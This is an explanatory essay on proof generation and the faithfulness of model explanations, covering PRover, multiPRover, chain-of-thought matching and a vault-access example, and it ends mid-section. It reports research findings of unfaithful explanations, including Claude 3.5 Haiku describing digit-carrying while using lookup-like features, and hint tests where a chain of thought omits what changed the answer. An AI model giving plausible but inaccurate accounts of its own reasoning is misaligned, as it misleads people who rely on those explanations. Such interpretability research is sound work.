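# Do several generated explanations reveal more about a model's reasoning than one?

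## Proofs, explanations and what it means for them to be faithful

A language model, a program that produces text by predicting how a passage continues, can both answer a question and explain its answer. The explanation may be a proof that cites premises or a chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before answering. One answer often has several correct justifications, and a model that chooses its words partly at random will write a different chain of thought each time it runs. Some researchers have therefore built systems that produce several explanations for one answer, partly in the hope that people will understand the model's reasoning better from the set than from any single explanation. Whether people do depends on what the set is evidence of, and a small logical task helps to distinguish the possibilities.

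### Reasoning from a rule base

A rule base is a list of facts and if-then rules in ordinary language. The task is to decide, from the rule base alone, whether a further statement is true or false. This task goes back to *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020). Earlier approaches often translated the sentences into formal logic first, which is hard to do reliably. Clark and colleagues instead trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, on the English sentences themselves. They generated small rule bases at random, each with 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules, worked out every consequence with a conventional program, and turned the results into English with templates. In one example, Bob is big, big people are rough and rough people are green, so it is true that Bob is green. Their models reached about 99% accuracy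 on rule bases that had not appeared in training.

Clark and colleagues showed that the network's answers match those of a formal reasoner, but left open whether it was "reasoning" and what that would mean for a neural network.

The following example adapts an access-control case from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, a benchmark of problems with several proofs each.

- P1. Emma has entered the correct PIN.
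- P2. Emma's fingerprint matches the one on file.
- P3. A security officer is escorting Emma.
- P4. If someone has entered the correct PIN, then they have clearance.
- P5. If someone's fingerprint matches the one on file, then they have clearance.
- P6. If someone has clearance, then they may enter the vault.
- P7. If a security officer is escorting someone, then that person may enter the vault.

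The statement "Emma may enter the vault" is true and follows in three ways: by PIN (P1, P4, P6), by fingerprint (P2, P5, P6) or with an escort (P3, P7).

A proof graph is a drawing of one such derivation. *PROVER* (Saha, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020), a system that outputs a proof along with its answer, uses facts and rules as the nodes. An arrow from a fact to a rule means the rule applies to the fact, and an arrow from one rule to another means the second rule applies to what the first produced. In this format, the PIN proof is P1 → P4 → P6 and the escort proof is P3 → P7. The intermediate conclusion, that Emma has clearance, does not appear. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020), a later proof generator, gives each intermediate conclusion its own node, so a reader can see what every step is supposed to establish.

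Now suppose the question is whether Bob may enter the vault, and the premises do not mention Bob. Clark and colleagues made the closed-world assumption, under which anything that cannot be derived counts as false, so the answer is "false". (Tafjord and colleagues also tried an open-world version, in which the answer would be "unknown".) The corresponding rule of inference is negation as failure, which allows a reasoner who cannot derive a statement to conclude its negation and use it in later steps. If we add a rule that anyone without clearance must sign the visitors' book, it follows that Bob must sign, although the proof uses no fact about Bob. Saha and colleagues mark the place of the missing fact with a node labelled NAF. When a statement cannot be derived at all, the "proof" in these datasets is the shortest failed branch of the search.

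Under negation as failure, removing premises can make a new conclusion follow, which never happens in ordinary deduction. Emma has clearance, so she need not sign the book, but if P1 and P2 were deleted, she would have to. The seven vault premises contain no "not", so this complication does not affect them.

### Minimal proofs

Counting proofs requires a rule for when a proof contains nothing superfluous. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of premises and $G$ the conclusion. A set $S \subseteq \mathcal{P}$ is a minimal proof of $G$ if and only if

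$$S \vdash G \quad \text{and} \quad S' \nvdash G \ \text{ for every } S' \subsetneq S.$$

That is, $S$ entails the conclusion and no smaller part of $S$ does. Wu and colleagues call this "minimal support". The set {P1, P2, P4, P6} entails that Emma may enter, but it is not minimal, because the conclusion still follows without P2.

Without negation, extra premises never undo a derivation, so removing premises one at a time is enough to check that a proof is minimal. In the PIN proof, the two rules have no fact to apply to without P1, the PIN does not lead to clearance without P4, and clearance does not lead to the vault without P6. The fingerprint proof is minimal for the same reasons, with P2 and P5 in place of P1 and P4. In the escort proof, P7 does not apply without P3, and P3 does not lead to the vault without P7. There are no other minimal proofs, because only P6 and P7 have the vault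 in their conclusions, P7 needs P3, and the clearance that P6 needs can come only from P4 with P1 or from P5 with P2.

The coverage of a generated set is the share of all valid minimal proofs that it contains. A system that found the PIN and escort proofs but missed the fingerprint proof would have a coverage of two thirds. Larger rule bases can allow far more proofs, and Tafjord and colleagues report questions with over 3,000.

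When a statement has several proofs, it is also harder to find out what the answer depends on by deleting sentences. Clark and colleagues deleted sentences from their rule bases one at a time and checked whether the model's answer changed. They called a sentence critical if it occurs in every proof of the statement. Deleting a critical sentence always changes a theorem prover's answer from "true" to "false". It changed their model's answer in 81% of some 20,000 cases. When they deleted an irrelevant sentence, the model kept its answer over 99% of the time.

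No premise in the vault example is critical. P6 comes closest, but the escort proof doesn't use it. A perfect reasoner would therefore still answer "true" if we deleted any single premise, and we wouldn't learn which proof it had used. The smallest deletion that makes the statement false removes two premises, P6 and either P3 or P7.

### Validity, plausibility, faithfulness and completeness

All three vault proofs are valid, meaning the conclusion follows from the premises they cite. A logic program can check this without information about which model, if any, wrote the proof.

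*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the true reasoning process behind a model's output. It distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on the explanation where it is wrong.

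Suppose a model answers "true" to the question about Emma and then prints all three proofs. It may have reasoned from the PIN to clearance to the vault. The fingerprint and escort proofs would then be post-hoc explanations, meaning that the model did not use them to compute its answer. It may instead have used both the PIN and the fingerprint, although either would have been enough. Or it may not have derived the answer at all. If most statements in its training data about people with several listed facts were true, the model could have learned to answer "true" whenever a person has several facts, and Emma has three. The printed proofs could be identical in all these cases, with perfect validity and full coverage, so nobody could tell from the proofs alone how the model reached its answer.

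In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount a similar case in arithmetic, which Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. To add 36 and 59, the model combined ordinary addition features with something like a lookup table for sums of a number near 36 and a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. That method is correct, and most readers would find the explanation plausible, but it leaves out the lookup table.

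An explanation can also be faithful and invalid. If the model answered "true" because the problem states several facts about Emma, then the faithful explanation is a bad argument. Barez and colleagues are somewhat inconsistent on this point. They give four conditions for a faithful chain of thought: the steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, the account must be complete, and the reasoning must be sound, meaning that it meets the standards of correct reasoning. They call the four jointly necessary, yet they concede that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason incorrectly. The concession seems right, since requiring soundness would make it impossible to explain a model's faulty reasoning faithfully.

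Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also argue that comparing it with correct answers supplied by people cannot settle the question, because those answers reflect a view of what the model ought to have done. The usual score for proof generators has much the same limitation. Saha and colleagues count a proof as correct if it exactly matches one of the reference proofs, which come from the logic of the rule base. A high score is therefore good evidence of validity but very little evidence of faithfulness. Tafjord and colleagues noted early on that nothing guaranteed that PRover "believed" its proofs, by which they meant that its question-answering part would agree with the individual steps.

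An explanation is complete to the extent that it mentions what influenced the answer. Researchers disagree about whether faithfulness requires completeness. Barez and colleagues treat completeness as part of faithfulness. In their view, an explanation need not describe every internal computation, but it must mention every causally important factor. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separate the two. They question a common test in which the experimenter puts a hint in the prompt, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, and counts the chain of thought as unfaithful if the hint changed the answer but the text does not mention it. They argue that a transformer's computation is spread across many parts of the network, so any account of it in linear prose has to leave things out, and an omission does not by itself make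 the account false.

Generating more explanations can in principle fix incompleteness, but it is much less clear how it could fix unfaithfulness. If the model used both the PIN and the fingerprint, the PIN proof is a true but partial account, and adding the fingerprint proof improves it. If the model used neither, the PIN proof misdescribes what the model did, and more proofs of the same kind only add to the misdescription. In practice, incompleteness and unfaithfulness both come in degrees, and Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will ever be strictly faithful. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

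Jacovi and Goldberg also identify an assumption in the literature that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. It follows that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for the same input and output. Under a strict reading, any system that offers three proofs about Emma as accounts of its reasoning is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg leave the assumption's merits for later discussion. It seems too strong for a model with some randomness in its output, which might rely on the PIN in one run and on the escort in the next. It is more plausible for a single run, because the three proofs cannot each be a complete account of one computation.

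### Three senses of "reveals more"

Saha, Yadav and Bansal (2021) write in *MULTIPROVER* that each proof in a set provides a different rationale for the answer and so makes the system more interpretable. In a claim like this, "reveals more" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Several explanations can show more of the rule base's valid proofs than one. Someone who has seen only the PIN proof does not know that Emma could also get in with an escort, and a second proof can show this. Measuring how many proofs the system found requires a complete list of the minimal proofs, which a logic program can produce for a small rule base. This can be done without knowing how the model works. The additional proofs are useful to anyone who wants to check the conclusion or find out how many ways there are into the vault, but they don't show how the model works.

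Testing whether several explanations reveal more of what influenced a particular answer requires intervening, which means changing one thing, holding the rest fixed and seeing whether the answer changes. In one of their tests, Zaman and Srivastava replace the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer stays the same, they count the text as not having contributed to it. One can also intervene on the premises, but the vault example shows that the results are easy to misread. If P1 is deleted and the answer turns to "false", the model evidently depended on the PIN, but it has also made a logical error, since two other routes remain open. If the answer stays "true", either the model never used the PIN or it used the PIN before and has now fallen back on another route. Deleting P2 and P3 instead leaves only the PIN route. An answer of "true" would then be consistent with the model being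 able to use that route, but would not establish that it had done so when all three were open.

Several explanations can reveal more about a model's behaviour over many runs, but this takes a large number of independent runs from the same prompt. Suppose someone puts the question about Emma to a model a hundred times, and 70 of the chains of thought argue from the PIN, 25 from the escort and 5 from the fingerprint. Those counts are a reasonable basis for predicting what the next chain of thought will say. Three proofs requested in a single reply don't provide the same evidence, because the request itself calls for variety, and a model that almost never mentions the fingerprint unprompted may list it when asked for every proof. The counts don't show which route led to any particular answer. They also record only what the model writes, and a model that always decided by the number of facts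 about Emma could produce the same 70, 25 and 5. Finding out what the model tends to rely on would take interventions repeated over many runs.

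## Generating several proofs in parallel

A parallel system generates all the proofs in a set at once, so none of them depends on another's finished graph. Saha and colleagues built such a system in 2021 as one of two variants of multiPRover, which extends their 2020 proof generator, PRover. PRover outputs only one proof per question.

### PRover

PRover consists of RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer with about 355 million parameters, and three small classifiers that use RoBERTa's output. RoBERTa turns each token of its input (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that depends on the surrounding text. It does not write text. Saha and colleagues give it a marker, then the facts and rules, then the question, and use the marker's embedding as a summary of the whole input.

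The answer classifier computes the probabilities of "true" and "false" from this summary. It does not take the proof as input, which matters for whether the proof is faithful.

The node classifier selects the premises. For each fact or rule, PRover averages the embeddings of the sentence's tokens, and the classifier turns the average into a probability that the sentence belongs in the proof. The NAF node has no sentence, so PRover computes its embedding from the summary. When Saha and colleagues used a random embedding instead, the share of test questions with a correct proof fell from 87.1% to 81.7%.

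For every ordered pair of nodes, the edge classifier estimates the probability that an arrow runs from the first to the second. Its input is the two nodes' embeddings and the difference between them, which changes sign when the order is reversed. The model can therefore give P4 → P6 a high probability and P6 → P4 a low one. Among the questions that needed the longest proofs, Saha and colleagues found only one proof whose sole fault was the direction of an arrow.

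The three classifiers and RoBERTa train together to reduce a loss, the sum of three cross-entropies, one per classifier. Cross-entropy falls as the model gives the correct label a higher probability. The edge loss leaves out arrows that no proof could contain, such as those between two facts or from a rule to a fact.

Choosing each edge separately could produce a graph in disconnected pieces. PRover therefore fixes the nodes first and then chooses the edges with an integer linear program, an optimisation problem with whole-number variables and a linear objective and constraints. Let $\phi_{mn}$ be the predicted probability of an edge from node $m$ to node $n$, and let $e_{mn}$ be 1 if the graph includes that edge and 0 if not. The program solves

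$$\max_{e}\ \sum_{m \neq n} \big[\phi_{mn}\, e_{mn} + (1-\phi_{mn})(1-e_{mn})\big].$$

An included edge adds $\phi_{mn}$ to the total and an omitted edge adds $1-\phi_{mn}$. Without constraints, the solution would include every edge with a probability above one half. The constraints are that edges join only selected nodes, that no edge ends in a fact, and that the graph is connected.

Suppose the node classifier has selected P1, P4 and P6 for the question about Emma, and the edge probabilities are 0.9 for P1 → P4, 0.4 for P4 → P6, 0.2 for P6 → P4 and 0.1 for P1 → P6. Without constraints, the highest-scoring graph has only the edge P1 → P4, which gives a total of 3.2 but leaves P6 unconnected. The best connected graph adds P4 → P6 and has a total of 3.0. This graph is the correct PIN proof.

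Connectedness is a property of the whole graph, so the program expresses it indirectly, through linear constraints on flow. It sends one unit of flow per node into a single node, lets the flow travel only along chosen edges (in either direction), and requires one unit to drain from each node. This is possible only if every node can be reached. The requirement had little effect in practice, since only 57 graphs were disconnected without it. Dropping all the structural constraints, in both training and assembly, had a larger effect and reduced the share of correct proofs to 81.9%.

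### The DU datasets and the scores

PRover and multiPRover both use datasets that Clark and colleagues generated. The five datasets are named DU0, DU1, DU2, DU3 and DU5, where DU stands for "depth up to". Each has 100,000 questions. A question's depth is the number of successive rule applications in its shallowest proof, and a depth of 0 means the statement is already among the facts. The question about Emma would have a depth of 1, because the escort proof applies one rule and the PIN proof applies two.

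Some rule bases describe people and their attributes, and others describe relations between animals, such as a cat chasing a dog. Half of the examples come from rule bases with negation. Clark and colleagues recorded the proofs of every derivable statement and drew true and false questions in equal numbers from the derivable and underivable statements. The split is 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, and no rule base appears in more than one part.

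Tafjord and colleagues later found occasional faults in the rule bases with negation. For example, a bug had let through a few that allow more than one consistent assignment of truth values. They regenerated the data, but the PRover and multiPRover results come from the original version, so they may contain a little noise.

In DU5, 87% of the examples have only one reference proof and 98% have three or fewer, although one training question has 1,350. Multiple proofs are more common for deeper questions. Saha and colleagues report that 7.2% of the depth-0 test questions have more than one proof, compared with 23.1% at depth 5.

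They score a generated set with four measures, again counting a proof as correct only if it exactly matches a reference.

- Proof precision is the share of the generated proofs that are correct.
- Proof recall is the share of the reference proofs that the system generated. For statements that can be derived, this is essentially coverage. For the rest, the reference is a failed branch of the search.
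- Proof F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, computed for each question and then averaged.
- Full accuracy is the share of questions for which the answer is right and the generated set is exactly the reference set.

If a system gave only the PIN and escort proofs for Emma, it would have a precision of 1, a recall of two thirds and an F1 of 0.8, and the question would count as a failure under full accuracy.

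The original PRover evaluation was more lenient because it required only one matching proof. Under that rule, PRover scored 87.1% on the DU5 test set, with 99.3% of answers correct. Its score fell from 98.4% at depth 0 to 65.1% at depth 5. An average proof at depth 5 had six of its seven edges right, but exact matching gave no partial credit. Under the 2021 evaluation, which required all the proofs, the same model's full accuracy was 81.2%.

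### Asking PRover for three proofs

The simplest way to get several proofs from PRover is to train it on all the reference proofs and take its best few graphs. Saha and colleagues tried this before they built anything new. They made each reference proof a separate training example, so a question with three proofs appeared three times. They called the resulting model PRover-all when it output one proof and PRover-top-p when it output the $p$ best, with $p = 3$. The table gives results on the DU5 test set, in percent, for both versions and for two attempted repairs.

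| System | Proofs generated | Precision | Recall | F1 | Full accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRover | one | 87.1 | 84.0 | 84.7 | 81.2 |
| PRover-all | one | 85.9 | 82.8 | 83.7 | 80.3 |
| PRover-top-p | always three | 33.3 | 86.7 | 47.2 | 0.0 |
| PRover-top-p with classifier | predicted number | 83.9 | 83.4 | 82.6 | 77.3 |
| PRover-top-p with threshold | until the score drops | 83.0 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 77.2 |

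Saha and colleagues give two reasons for the collapse. One is that training treats the proofs as unrelated, so the model gets conflicting labels for the same input. Across Emma's three proofs, P6 appears twice and every other premise once. If the model fitted these examples as closely as it could, it would give P6 a probability of two thirds and every other premise one third. Keeping only the premises with a probability above one half would then leave just P6, which proves nothing by itself. The conflict arises only for the 13% of questions with more than one proof, which is consistent with the small drop from PRover to PRover-all.

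The way PRover-top-p picks its runners-up makes matters worse. If $q_i$ is the predicted probability of node $i$, and $v_i$ is 1 when the node is in the set and 0 when it is not, the system ranks node sets by

$$\sum_i \big[q_i v_i + (1-q_i)(1-v_i)\big].$$

The best set contains every node with a probability above one half. The second-best set reverses only the decision on the node whose probability is closest to one half, and the third-best reverses only the decision on the next closest, so each differs from the best set by exactly one node. No minimal proof contains another, so two minimal proofs with different premises differ by at least two nodes. The fingerprint proof, for example, differs from the PIN proof by four nodes, because it uses P2 and P5 instead of P1 and P4. If the best set is a minimal proof, then neither the second-best nor the third-best set can be one.

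This helps to explain why recall rose from 82.8% to 86.7% when the model was allowed three attempts, even though Saha and colleagues say that the later proofs are always incorrect. Some of the later proofs must have been right. Based on the ranking formula, this probably happened when the top set was wrong by one node and a lower-ranked set corrected it. The additional attempts mostly gave the model another chance at the same proof.

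The other reason is that the system always produces three proofs. For a question with one reference proof, precision can therefore be at most one third, and the output cannot pass the test of full accuracy. The score of zero is less damning than it looks, because only questions with exactly three reference proofs could have passed.

Both repairs try to get the number of proofs right. In one, a separate RoBERTa classifier reads the rule base and the question and predicts how many proofs there are. In the other, the system stops once the gap in score between one proof and the next exceeds a threshold, which Saha and colleagues tuned on the validation set. Precision recovered to about 83%, but neither version reached the F1 of the original PRover, which looks for only one proof. One would expect this, since the repairs reduce the number of bad candidates without adding better ones.

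### Predicting the whole set at once

PRover gives each node and each edge one label, present or absent. Multilabel-multiPRover, the parallel variant of multiPRover, gives each of them $p$ labels, one for each of $p$ output slots, and each slot holds one proof. With three slots for Emma, P6 could have the labels 1, 1, 0, because it belongs to the PIN and fingerprint proofs, and P7 could have 0, 0, 1. Each proof now has its own set of labels, so the three proofs no longer conflict in the training data. The integer linear program then assembles the graph in each slot as before.

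All the slots use the same node and edge embeddings, which Saha and colleagues describe as "implicit conditioning" between the proofs. During training, an error in any slot changes these shared embeddings, so they have to contain enough information to distinguish the proofs. But the dependence is weak, because no slot's output is used to compute another's. The final assembly also allows two slots to hold the same graph.

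Questions have different numbers of proofs, so Saha and colleagues fill unused slots with empty graphs. With three slots, a question with one proof has one real target and two empty ones, and the model learns the number of proofs by learning which slots to leave empty. Because 87% of questions have a single proof, more than half of all targets are empty. Raising the number of slots, $p$, adds more empty targets, and the validation F1 fell slightly, from 87.9 with two slots to 86.6 with five. But a model with three slots can never give a complete set for the 2% of questions that have more than three proofs.

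The additional labels add few parameters, so Multilabel-multiPRover is about the same size as PRover regardless of the number of slots. With three slots, it trains faster than PRover-all, taking 3.6 hours per pass through the data instead of 5.0, because it handles all of a question's proofs in one example.

### The Hungarian loss

Training a model with several slots requires matching each slot to a reference proof. Proofs have no natural order, so $p$ proofs can be listed in $p!$ equally good ways. If the loss always compared slot 1 with the first proof in the file, it would penalise a model for producing the right proofs in another order.

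Suppose the model has two slots and Emma's fingerprint is not on file, so only the PIN and escort proofs remain. The table shows the loss for each pairing.

| | PIN proof | Escort proof |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Slot 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Slot 1 is close to the escort proof and slot 2 is close to the PIN proof. If the file lists the PIN proof first, comparing in that order gives a loss of 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, and training would push both slots away from nearly correct answers. Swapping the references gives 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The Hungarian loss uses the matching with the lower total, so training moves each slot closer to the proof it already resembles.

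In general, let $\hat{n}^i$ and $\hat{e}^i$ be the node and edge probabilities in slot $i$, and let $y_n^{j}$ and $y_e^{j}$ be the correct labels for reference proof $j$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_H = \min_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{p} \Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(\hat{n}^i, y_n^{\pi(i)}\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big(\hat{e}^i, y_e^{\pi(i)}\big)\Big],$$

where CE is cross-entropy and $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one assignments of references to slots. The name comes from the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best assignment without trying all $p!$ of them. Training minimises this loss plus the loss for the answer.

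Saha and colleagues took the loss from work on predicting other kinds of sets, such as the objects in an image. Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2019), in *Deep Set Prediction Networks*, explain why the assignment should be one-to-one. A simpler loss compares each prediction with its nearest reference and each reference with its nearest prediction, but it is zero for the prediction $\{a, a, b\}$ when the target is $\{a, b, b\}$. This weakness would matter for proofs because the targets can include empty graphs. If the targets were the PIN proof and two empty graphs, a model that output the PIN proof twice and one empty graph would have a loss of zero. A one-to-one matching has to pair the second copy with an empty graph, which increases the loss.

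Matching does not solve what Zhang and colleagues call the "responsibility problem" in networks with numbered outputs. Suppose a network reports the colours of two objects, and output 1 has learned to report blue while output 2 reports red or green. If an image contains a red and a green object, output 1 must suddenly report one of the colours that output 2 used to report. Such jumps are hard for networks to learn. Zhang and colleagues avoided them by designing a network whose outputs are interchangeable, but Multilabel-multiPRover adopts only the loss and keeps its outputs numbered.

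The direct evidence that the loss function helps comes from the other variant of multiPRover, which generates proofs one after another. That variant's validation F1 fell from 89.0 to 85.6 when Saha and colleagues compared the proofs in a fixed order. They did not report the same test for the parallel model, so the loss function's benefit there is plausible but unmeasured.

### Results

On the DU5 test set, Multilabel-multiPRover scored higher than PRover on both proof F1 (87.0 against 84.7) and full accuracy (83.8% against 81.2%). Recall rose from 84.0% to 87.3%, while precision barely changed, from 87.1% to 87.2%. The parallel model found more of the reference proofs without making a larger share of mistakes, which PRover-top-p could not do.

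The gain is small in absolute terms. Saha and colleagues calculated that a perfect system limited to one proof per question would have a recall of 92% on DU5, because few questions have a second proof. Multilabel-multiPRover, which could generate up to three proofs per question, still had a recall below that. Most of the missing recall came from errors in individual proofs, and would have remained even if every question had only one proof.

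The parallel model did worse than PRover-all at depth 5, where several proofs are most common, with an F1 of 64.9 against 67.7. Nearly a quarter of the questions at that depth have more than one proof. At depth 0 it was ahead, at 97.8 against 93.8. It also did slightly worse than PRover on Birds-Electricity, with an F1 of 78.8 against 80.7. This set has about 5,000 questions on hand-written rule bases that neither model had trained on. Each question has exactly one proof, so being able to produce more could only lower the score. The parallel model was ahead of PRover-all, at 95.2 against 93.0, on rule bases that crowdworkers had paraphrased into more natural English, with similar paraphrases in the training data.

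These results date from 2020 and 2021, when another system was already generating single proofs more accurately. In December 2020, Tafjord and colleagues reported that ProofWriter, which writes out a proof as text, produced a correct one for 96.2% of the DU5 test questions, compared with PRover's 87.1%. At depth 5, the figures were 86.4% and 65.1%. ProofWriter used a model with 11 billion parameters, about thirty times as many as RoBERTa, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of generating text, but it does show that PRover's low scores on deep questions were not a limit of the task.

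### Matching chains of thought

Matching a set of outputs to a set of targets has outlasted the proof classifiers. Jia, Wang and Kasiviswanathan (2025) apply it to chains of thought in *Training Large Language Models To Reason In Parallel With Global Forking Tokens*. They reserve six numbered tags, any of which can open a chain of thought, and train a 32-billion-parameter language model on 1,000 questions with four worked solutions each. The solutions come from several other models, including DeepSeek-R1, Gemini and Claude.

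At each training step, their method measures how well the model predicts the start of each solution after each tag. The Hungarian algorithm then matches the four solutions to four of the six tags so that the total loss is as low as possible, and the model trains on those pairs. The tags work like multiPRover's slots, except that the two left over go unused instead of being given empty targets. When the trained model answers a question, it can write six independent chains of thought in parallel, one for each tag.

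The matching clearly affected how varied the chains were. When Jia and colleagues assigned the solutions to tags at random, changing the tag had no meaningful effect on the length or accuracy of the reasoning. With the best matching, the tags led to chains of consistently different lengths, and two of the tags gave shorter and less accurate ones. The gain in accuracy was modest. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, a majority vote over the six chains was right 73.9% of the time with the best matching, compared with 67.6% with random matching and 70.0% with ordinary training on the same solutions. The advantage over ordinary training was little more than one problem.

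In a further experiment, the four solutions to each question always came from the same four sources. No labels identified the sources during training, yet one tag became associated with DeepSeek-R1's solutions and another with Gemini's. The chains from such a model differ at least partly because they imitate different teachers, so their variety is not evidence that each line of reasoning contributed to any particular answer.

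## Generating each explanation in view of the earlier ones

Iterative-multiPRover, the other variant of multiPRover, generates proofs one at a time, using the embeddings behind each proof to compute the next. Similarly, a language model can write a second chain of thought after the first in the same response. In both cases, the earlier explanation may help the model find another, but it may also lead it to repeat itself.

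### Iterative-multiPRover

Like PRover, the model begins with an embedding for each node and each ordered pair of nodes. Let $k$ be the number of nodes, including NAF, and $d$ the length of a node embedding. The node embeddings form a table $N^1$ with $k$ rows and $d$ columns. The edge embeddings form a table $E^1$ with $k^2$ rows and $3d$ columns, because each row contains two node embeddings and their difference. For the question about Emma, $k$ is 8, so $E^1$ has 64 rows. The node and edge classifiers turn the two tables into the probabilities for the first proof.

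To get the second proof, Saha and colleagues update both tables:

$$T^1 = W^{(1)}E^1W^{(2)}, \qquad N' = [N^1; T^1]\,W^{(3)},$$

$$N^2 = \mathrm{Transformer}(N'), \qquad E^2 = \mathrm{Transformer}(E^1).$$

Each $W$ is a matrix of learned weights. $W^{(1)}$ condenses the $k^2$ rows about edges into $k$ rows, one per node, and $W^{(2)}$ shortens each row from $3d$ numbers to $d$. The model then joins each node's row of $T^1$ to its row of $N^1$, and $W^{(3)}$ shortens the result to $d$ numbers. Each row of $N'$ therefore combines information about one premise with information about the connections between premises. One more transformer turns $N'$ into $N^2$ by letting each row depend on all the others, and another turns $E^1$ into $E^2$. The second of these does not use the node table, because Saha and colleagues think $E^1$ already contains the relevant information about the nodes.

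The classifiers then compute the second proof's probabilities from $N^2$ and $E^2$, and the model repeats the update for the third. It stops when it generates an empty graph or reaches a fixed maximum number of proofs. With a maximum of four, a perfect run on the question about Emma would produce the PIN, fingerprint and escort proofs in some order and then an empty graph. The iterative model needs only one empty graph even when several slots are unused.

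The second proof depends on the embeddings that produced the first proof, but not on the first proof itself, because the update equations contain neither the first proof's probabilities nor its assembled graph. For example, if the integer linear program added a missing arrow to the first graph, the correction would not affect the second. This dependence is looser than in a language model that has its own earlier text as input.

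Saha and colleagues expected the dependence to help because different proofs of a statement often overlap. In about 75% of the examples with four proofs, all four share at least one node and one edge. Emma's three proofs have no such common part. Suppose instead that nobody is escorting her and that a new premise, P8, requires anyone who may enter the vault to wear a badge. Two proofs then show that Emma must wear a badge, P1 → P4 → P6 → P8 and P2 → P5 → P6 → P8, and both end in P6 → P8. A model that has found this ending could keep it and change only the beginning.

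The 75% figure applies to at most 2% of the examples in DU5, however, and the main experiments limited both variants to three proofs.

### Comparing the two variants

On the DU5 test set, the iterative model had a proof F1 of 88.7 and a full accuracy of 85.5%, compared with 87.0 and 83.8% for the parallel model. Its precision and recall were both nearly two points higher, but its recall of 89.0% was still below the 92% ceiling for a single-proof system. On the paraphrased rule bases, the iterative model had a smaller lead, with an F1 of 96.0 against 95.2.

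The difference between the two variants grew with question depth. The table gives the share of test questions with more than one proof and each model's proof F1, all in percent.

| Depth | Several proofs | PRover-all | Parallel | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 | 93.8 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| 1 | 10.3 | 88.0 | 92.8 | 93.5 |
| 2 | 15.7 | 80.8 | 86.1 | 87.1 |
| 3 | 17.7 | 78.0 | 80.7 | 83.0 |
| 4 | 19.9 | 71.1 | 72.3 | 77.2 |
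| 5 | 23.1 | 67.7 | 64.9 | 70.6 |

At depth 5, where the parallel model fell behind PRover-all, the iterative model did better than both. Saha and colleagues attribute this to joint training and explicit conditioning, since multiple proofs are more common at greater depths. But deeper questions also need longer proofs, which are harder to get right even when there is only one, and more than three quarters of the depth-5 questions have a single proof. Saha and colleagues do not report the separate scores for single-proof and multiple-proof questions that would show where the gain came from.

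Birds-Electricity offers a partial check, because every question in it has exactly one proof. The iterative model's full accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 78.1% for the parallel model and 80.7% for PRover. Its recall, which an extra proof does not lower, was 82.7%, compared with 79.1% for the parallel model. The gap in recall is almost as large as the gap in full accuracy, so nearly all of the advantage over the parallel model came from finding the proof rather than from avoiding extra ones. Since several proofs could not be more informative than one here, the gain shows only that the iterative model is better at predicting proofs.

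Saha and colleagues suggest that training on several proofs teaches the model how relevant each premise is, which then helps even when there is only one proof. That may be right, but the iterative model's larger size could also explain the improvement. With a maximum of three proofs, it has 742 million parameters, while the parallel model has 361 million. Each additional proof adds 127 million parameters for its own pair of transformers. These transformers also process the information further before the model predicts the later proofs, which could help with long derivations whether or not an earlier proof is useful.

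The results with less training data are consistent with this. With 10,000 training examples, the iterative model had an F1 of 41.4 and the parallel one 41.5. The iterative model was ahead by 0.6 points with 30,000 examples, 0.8 with 50,000 and 1.7 with all 70,000. Saha and colleagues attribute this pattern to the iterative model's larger number of parameters, which need more data to train.

Saha and colleagues also argue that a larger PRover would not be enough. Their best evidence is the iterative model trained without the Hungarian loss, which had the same additional transformers but reached a validation F1 of only 85.6, against PRover's 85.5, so size alone did not produce the gain. But this experiment tests the loss function, not the conditioning. In another ablation, they removed the edge information from the node update but kept the rest of the chain, and F1 fell only from 89.0 to 88.5.

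The missing comparison would give the parallel model equally large transformers for each proof, all starting from $N^1$ and $E^1$. If the iterative model still did better, the earlier proofs' embeddings would be the more likely cause.

The results for different maximum numbers of proofs complicate both explanations. With a maximum of two, the iterative model's validation F1 was 87.7 and the parallel model's was 87.9, although the iterative model was much larger and could use the first proof's embeddings to compute the second. The iterative model scored higher only when the maximum was raised to three, by 89.0 to 87.3, and it was still ahead at four and five. Saha and colleagues used one random seed for all their experiments, so it is hard to know how much of this pattern would recur if they retrained the models.

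The iterative model's mistakes can mislead people who use its proofs as explanations. Of its wrong proofs, 58% had more nodes and edges than the reference proof. For example, a proof might use both Emma's correct PIN and her matching fingerprint to show that she may enter the vault. The conclusion follows, but a reader could wrongly think that she needed both.

### Several chains of thought in one response

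Puerto, Chubakov and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to free text in *Fine-Tuning on Diverse Reasoning Chains Drives Within-Inference CoT Refinement in LLMs*. They trained language models to write several chains of thought before giving one final answer, a method they call Diverse Chain of Thought (DCoT).

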